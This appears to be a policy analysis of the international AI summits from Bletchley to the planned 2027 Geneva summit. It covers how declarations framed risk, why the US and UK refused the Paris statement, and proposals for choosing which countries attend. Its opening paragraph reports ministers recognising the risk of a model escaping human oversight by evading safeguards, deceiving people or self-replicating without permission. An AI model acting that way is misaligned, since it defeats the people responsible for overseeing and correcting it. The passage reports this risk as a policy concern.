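In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministers recognise that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. They say the same of a model that could escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe unless developers take precautions, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

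The difference may arise only because leaders often leave detail to their ministers. Even so, Nigeria, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia all accepted the wording on weapons and self-replication, which counts against the idea that governments need a small, friendly group before they can be frank about danger.

China's absence may not explain why the ministers' statement was so specific, since there is little reason to think China objected to the risks themselves. Matt Clifford, the British negotiator, had seen much the same risks on a Beijing research institute's list in 2023, and China had signed the Bletchley passage on catastrophic harm.

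Governments can also use a separate text to agree that others worry too much about AI risk. During the New Delhi summit, the United States and India issued a joint declaration promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. China and the Europeans were not parties to it, so the two governments did not have to negotiate with anyone who wanted to include more about risk.

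### Longer guest lists and missing groups

Inviting more countries did not lead to a longer list of harms. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, about three times as many as endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but it has the shortest list of harms of the summit declarations and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) addresses unequal access, the concern that governments of the Global South have pressed hardest. It has passages on affordable connectivity, access to AI resources and barriers to research. The African Union's 2024 strategy had warned of bias, unemployment, electronic waste and the loss of indigenous knowledge. None of these is in the declaration, although 12 African countries endorsed it. The closest passage is a sentence on AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources.

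The two Bletchley texts give some support to the idea that inviting more countries broadens the concerns in an agreement. The declaration, with eight signatories from the Global South, has a passage on the digital divide and the development gap. The testing statement contains only an offer to help developing countries build their own testing capacity. But the Seoul leaders, who included no Global South governments, also promised to bridge digital divides and promote linguistic diversity. Rich countries can evidently write such passages without Global South governments present, though they may not put the same effort into carrying them out.

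The treatment of workers' concerns fits the idea that absent groups lose out, at least at first. Britain invited no trade union to Bletchley, and the declaration lists employment among the areas of daily life where AI brings both opportunities and risks but does not mention job losses. The Paris statement goes much further. It includes a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and refers to "working conditions and social dialogue". "Social dialogue" is the standard European term for talks between employers and unions, so French officials would not have needed a union at the summit to suggest it. In New Delhi the subject narrowed again, to training and reskilling.

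Attending a summit also didn't guarantee that a participant's concerns would appear in the agreed text. Scientists at Bletchley warned about the concentration of power that the internet had produced, and other participants discussed monopolies, but the Bletchley Declaration mentions neither. Fifteen months later, the Paris statement included "avoiding market concentration" among its priorities. The earlier discussions may have influenced this. France also had a clear interest in the subject, since most of the dominant AI companies are American.

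### The American and British refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain both attended the Paris summit in February 2025, so exclusion does not explain why they refused to sign its statement. They gave different reasons for refusing.

The Law Gazette reported that the American government declined to set out its reasons, so the best public guide to them is JD Vance's speech. In a recording broadcast by Tri States Public Radio (2025), the vice-president called for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and attacked European regulation as a burden on American companies. DW reported that he also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

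This explains the administration's attitude better than it explains the refusal to sign, because the Paris statement would not have imposed any rules on American companies. Heise's *AI summit in Paris*, citing Politico, reported that the Americans objected to wording about the "sustainable" and "inclusive" use of AI. That account is second-hand, but it fits the timing. President Trump had issued an executive order on 23 January that aimed to "enhance America's dominance in AI", according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*, and the summit opened 18 days later. Worldcrunch described the statement as the first international document drafted since Trump's return to office, but preparations had begun months earlier, under President Biden.

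Britain was only slightly more forthcoming. Its spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement.

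Reporters wondered whether Britain was following Washington, but Downing Street denied it. A spokesman said "This isn't about the US" and described the decision as a matter of national interest (The Independent, *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'*, 2025). Five months later, Baroness Twycross (2025), a culture minister, gave the same explanation in almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

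The British complaint about security accurately describes the Paris statement, which contains nothing on weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. The statement commends Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, but it leaves out the thresholds ministers had planned to have ready for Paris. France, India, Canada, Kenya and Chile had all backed that plan in Seoul, and all five signed the Paris statement.

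The British explanation is harder to accept because Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. That text has even less on governance and national security. It refers to "potential security aspects" of AI without describing any, and relies on voluntary measures led by industry. If those were Britain's real objections in Paris, it should have refused again. The obvious difference in New Delhi was that the United States was signing too. Two decisions are weak evidence, and the British government may have decided that another refusal would achieve nothing, or valued good relations with India. Still, they give some reason to doubt the claim that Britain's refusal in Paris had nothing to do with the United States.

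Some of France's guests could not accept the statement, but its wording was already final, so their refusals did not change it. The list of signatories therefore resulted from how the statement framed risk, whereas the usual argument about guest lists assumes that who attends determines how risk is framed.

### American approval in New Delhi

The United States was invited to every summit in the series, so the guest list does not explain why its position changed between 2024 and 2025. Under Biden, it signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul. Under Trump, it refused to sign the one in Paris but later endorsed the one in New Delhi.

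Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". SpaceDaily reported that he welcomed the summit's change of name from "safety" to "impact" and criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", giving climate as an example. He also told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

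MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, pointed out that the New Delhi Declaration's emphasis on voluntary measures matched the administration's position. The United States had reportedly objected to the Paris statement, which had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title. Neither word appears in the New Delhi Declaration.

India had no obvious reason to avoid the two words, since it had co-chaired the Paris summit and signed the statement there. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) used "inclusive" to describe India's aims. If the drafters removed the words so that the United States could sign, then the best example of a host adjusting a text to suit a guest involves the United States rather than China. Nobody involved has confirmed this, and the only evidence is that the words are missing and the American government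 is known to dislike them.

India also wanted as many signatures as possible. It delayed the declaration by a day to "maximise" them, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. That aim gave India good reason to remove anything that might put a government off. With 90 countries to satisfy, many objections were possible, and not only from the United States, the most powerful of them.

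Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the American endorsement, suggesting that Washington might support voluntary cooperation on AI even while opposing formal global institutions. That is probably right, but the New Delhi text shows that such cooperation may produce statements that contain little about risk.

### The host's interests

The hosts' priorities explain much of what the texts contain. Soon after Bletchley, CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* noted that Britain had "considerable license to develop an agenda consistent with national AI goals" and predicted that South Korea and France would have the same opportunity, which both later used.

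South Korea, a leading maker of computer chips, hosted the summit where ministers encouraged the use of "low-power AI chips" to save energy. Its science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, promoted the same idea when the summit closed. The Paris statement has a passage on open AI models. CSIS had pointed out more than a year earlier that these models were central to French industrial policy. Before the New Delhi summit, NDTV reported that India would push for accessible and affordable AI, and the adopted declaration closely matched that plan.

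Commercial interest is hard to separate from these priorities. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article on the Paris summit, describes France and the EU turning from strict regulation towards investment to compete with the United States and China. Fortune found a similar emphasis on investment at the New Delhi summit, where, according to Brookings, American officials encouraged other countries to build their AI systems on American chips, cloud services and models. A government seeking investment or sales has little reason to fill a declaration with warnings.

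Commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation, because it was present at Bletchley too. Ten companies joined the testing statement, and Sunak wanted AI firms to invest in Britain. Yet the Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm and gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for preventing it. Some of those companies' leaders were talking publicly about extreme risks in 2023, so a warning about future models did not obviously hurt their business. Making voluntary commitments legally binding might have hurt it. Several participants suggested this at Bletchley, but none of the texts included it.

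The host's priorities affect both the guest list and the text, which makes it hard to isolate the guest list's effect by comparing summits. Britain wanted to discuss the most capable models, so it chose a small summit with many AI developers. India wanted to spread the technology widely, so it invited over 100 countries. The Bletchley and New Delhi texts differ as their guest lists would suggest, but a British summit with India's guests might still have produced a text about frontier AI.

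### The order of events

Britain set the agenda for Bletchley before it formally invited China. It published the summit's five objectives, all about frontier AI or the benefits of developing it safely, two weeks before it confirmed the invitation. When Bradford wrote that China's presence would change the agenda, the guest list was still open, but Britain had already chosen the summit's subject.

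These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because a host can anticipate a guest's objections. Newspapers had reported in August that Britain was keen to invite China. Officials who expected China to come might have chosen frontier AI partly because China could accept it. In that case, they could have left surveillance out from the start, and no draft would show its removal. Clifford has said the British expected only a thin agreement with China, but he did not name any subject they gave up to get it.

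Diplomats normally leave a few disputed passages of a summit statement in brackets for leaders to resolve, as Worldcrunch explains, but the Paris statement was settled before the summit began. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the EU's member governments finished voting to endorse it on 6 February, four days before the opening. Nothing that ministers, companies or campaigners said at the Grand Palais could therefore have added a risk to the statement. Governments that the French had consulted earlier might have done so, whether or not they attended.

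Some governments apparently signed a text without attending the meeting that adopted it. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* counted representatives of 19 countries at the summit, but 27 countries backed the ministers' statement. If that count is right, some of the eight signatories missing from Britain's published list sent no one. The Bletchley Declaration does not list New Zealand among the countries represented at the Bletchley summit, but New Zealand joined the declaration almost a year later, on 23 October 2024.

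Earlier drafts would be much better evidence of the guest list's effect than dates or final texts. The New Delhi draft that the Council of the European Union circulated was a revised version, and it already lacked the words "risk", "safety", "inclusive" and "sustainable". If the previous version contained them, India removed them during the negotiations, and officials in 27 European capitals may know which government asked for this.

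## Proposed rules for deciding who attends

The host of each AI summit so far has chosen its own guests. Velasco and colleagues compare this with three alternatives: a fixed membership based on criteria, a permanent core group plus guests the host chooses, and admission for every country. They recommend combining the first two, which they call a two-track approach. They wrote their memo before the Paris summit of February 2025, and it appeared as a preprint in January 2026.

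### The two-track proposal

Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as today's most powerful ones. Its subjects would include cross-border risks and differences between national regulations. Track 2 would look at how AI can serve the public interest and how it affects society, and many more countries could take part.

Velasco and colleagues suggest four criteria for Track 1: a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over organisations that build state-of-the-art systems, its concentration of expert talent, and its AI regulation, in force or in preparation. They join the criteria with "and/or" and set no thresholds, so a country might qualify by meeting only one. They name 16 potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United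 Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

These 16 would set the Track 1 agenda, choose future hosts from among themselves, and form a steering committee that could propose guests for Track 2. The host would set the Track 2 agenda and could also invite guests to that track. Velasco and colleagues also want political declarations to be concentrated in Track 1, so most governments at a summit might have no main declaration to sign.

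The leading AI companies would join Track 1, but only as observers if membership were limited to countries. Velasco and colleagues expect companies to bring technical knowledge and to carry out what the summit agrees. They think the companies should be fairly easy to choose because only a handful work on advanced AI. But 20 developers have signed the Seoul safety commitments, and the memo has no criteria for choosing among them. One of its main co-authors, Don Wallace, works for Google DeepMind, which would presumably get a seat. The memo does state that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

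Velasco and colleagues are much vaguer about civil society. They call its perspective essential and point to the French working groups and side events as one way to include it, but they do not offer it a seat in Track 1. A rights group could have less access than the ten civil society organisations had in the Paris working group on governance.

Members would review the criteria periodically, as new countries became capable of building advanced systems. The memo does not specify how often, or who would decide on a new applicant. If the existing members decided, they would be voting on whether to share their influence. There is a similar problem at the start, because someone has to choose the first members before there is a group to agree on the criteria.

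The main benefit would be predictability. China's seat would depend on its AI industry, whereas its invitation to New Delhi seems to have depended partly on better relations with India. Hosts would lose some of their freedom over whom to invite, and the governments left in Track 2 would probably object.

### Bletchley Park's guest list under the Track 1 criteria

The table applies these criteria to the European Union and the 28 countries, including Britain, that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 summit. A country counts as having jurisdiction over a leading developer if it is home to a company that signed the Seoul commitments. Britain also counts because Google DeepMind is based in London.

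| Result | Parties | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, with a leading developer | Canada, China, France, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| Stay on other grounds | Australia, European Union, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, Spain | 9 |
| Leave Track 1 | Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine | 13 |
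| Added | None | 0 |

Britain had already invited all 16 parties that Velasco and colleagues name, so their rule would only have removed guests, including every African and Latin American country. Britain's published guest list had New Zealand in place of Chile, but neither country is among the 16.

The criteria do not fully explain which countries stay and which leave. Ireland and Spain apply the same EU law on AI, so regulation cannot explain why Spain stays and Ireland leaves. Switzerland could claim a place for its expert talent. In GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a consultation report for the Swiss government, contributors pointed to the country's two federal technical universities and to Apertus, a Swiss open-source model. A stricter reading that required a leading developer would exclude Germany, Japan and India. Velasco and colleagues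 call their list "potential", and it evidently relies on judgement as well as the four criteria.

Switzerland would be outside Track 1, and only Track 1 members could bid to host a summit, so Geneva could not have been chosen for 2027. Yet Velasco and colleagues also want neutral venues, because these make it easier for all the major AI powers to attend.

Track 1 also closely resembles the group behind the Bletchley statement on safety testing, with the same ten countries and the EU, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The biggest change would be to include China in the inner group, which Britain had not publicly done. The objections that British MPs and allies raised in 2023 would be stronger here, because Track 1 would be the natural place to discuss how governments test models. The United States now talks to China about AI directly, but it would probably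 object too, since it has rejected global governance of the technology.

### Universal membership through the United Nations

The UN does not have to decide which governments deserve to attend. The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the same time as AI for Good, the annual UN technology fair described in Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre*. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

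The scientific panel is limited to 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Under a written procedure, the UN secretary-general proposes the experts and the General Assembly, which includes all the member states, appoints them.

Universal membership gives a meeting legitimacy that an invited group lacks, but it probably also leads to weaker agreements. Velasco and colleagues warn of slow decisions, watered-down results and an agenda that grows too broad. Money is another limit. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution.

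Giving every state a seat also leaves out people outside government. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, raised this at the Dialogue on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that promotes human rights online. He called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in the words of Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), and said the UN should set an example in its own practices. Companies might also object, because they have been closer to the negotiations at AI summits than they could expect to be at the UN.

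Velasco and colleagues want the summits to work with the UN rather than compete with it. The summits would concentrate on the most advanced systems and pass what they learn to the UN's wider Dialogue, and the two would coordinate their schedules. That would give the excluded governments a forum, though the smaller group would still have met first.

### A small group of leading AI states

A host could go further than Track 1 and invite only the most advanced AI countries. Velasco and colleagues expect such a group to decide faster and agree on more, but to lose some legitimacy. The host would have to choose members by either capability or trust. A group based strictly on capability would include China and leave out most American allies, while one based on trust would leave out China and could not set rules for Chinese developers.

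The United States has built a group based on trust. On 15 November 2026 it announced a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), they promised to work together to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technologies. Eight of the ten countries are potential Track 1 members, but Track 1 could hardly have agreed to this text, because much of the concern about smuggling is that chips will reach China.

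China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". The State Department had said when the initiative began that it was not meant to isolate any country. European governments may also object, since Britain is the only European signatory.

The smallest possible group is the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. Their talks suggest that even a group of two can move slowly. Their planned channel for AI incidents was still not working in mid-November, and VOA reported that they were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. Every other government would also have to accept whatever the two agreed.

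### What Switzerland has announced for Geneva

Switzerland has announced a theme for the Geneva summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official page from the Swiss communications office, lists governments, international organisations, academia, the private sector and civil society as participants. It does not give a rule for choosing among them, mention China, or specify whether every government will be invited.

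Other Swiss statements point towards a broad guest list. Officials chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to reflect inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Rösti has said Switzerland will emphasise the participation of developing countries. Switzerland would also find it awkward to leave out China while advertising its neutrality.

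The biggest change may be the loss of the meeting of heads of state and government, which Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reports the government has dropped to save money. In July, NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* had still reported that "world leaders" were expected. Without the meeting, Switzerland would not have to decide whom to seat there, a question Britain answered by keeping China out of view. It would also lose some of the attention that makes other governments willing to negotiate.

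The main event of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and companies are to pay part of that. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promises that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. The promise does not cover invitations, so a sponsor might still receive better access than a charity that cannot pay.

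Anyone shut out of the summit may be able to attend a "Road to Geneva" event beforehand. The government describes these events as open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The organisers approved C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, a conference near Lausanne on 10 November 2026, as one of them. Thomas Schneider, the communications office's ambassador for international affairs, also promised in *From New Delhi to Geneva* to help communities with fewer resources navigate the many AI forums. This could be useful to a small ministry or charity, but neither the events nor the guidance gives anyone a say in the final text.

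Switzerland has also moved a little towards the continuity that Velasco and colleagues want from their proposed "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts work together. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes close collaboration with India during the preparations. Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* reports that President Guy Parmelin called the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, a partner for Geneva. None of the three hosts has said whether the partners will help choose the guests.

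### Questions to ask about a guest list

Contributors to the GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace consultation repeatedly asked Switzerland to be open about how it sets the agenda, selects participants and uses the advice it receives. An observer can check for this openness at any summit by asking five questions.

1. Who chose the guests? A host should be able to name the officials responsible and anyone outside its government who had a say, such as the next host or a sponsor. In Geneva's case, Fabiola Gianotti coordinates the preparations and Rösti's department leads them, but the August announcements do not assign the guest list to either.
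2. What rule did they use? The rule should come out before the invitations, and someone else should be able to apply it and get roughly the same list. Britain's phrase "leading AI nations" fails this test because it would not have produced Rwanda. The Track 1 criteria do better, but they cannot separate Spain from Ireland.
3. Who saw the drafts, and when? A host can keep a draft private and still publish the dates on which each government, company or campaign group received it. For India's declaration, only the EU's date is public.
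4. Who was admitted to the closed sessions? Hosts often cite confidentiality, but they can protect what people said without hiding who was there. The Zurich roundtable on 1 April 2026 was by invitation only and did not attribute comments to anyone, yet its report has a list of participants. A similar list from Bletchley would have settled whether Wu Zhaohui attended on the second day.
5. Did the host publish the refusals? These include governments that declined to come, groups the host turned away, and guests who were offered a text and would not sign it. Without them, an empty seat could mean either exclusion or a boycott. China's absence from the safety testing statement at Bletchley is still open to both readings.
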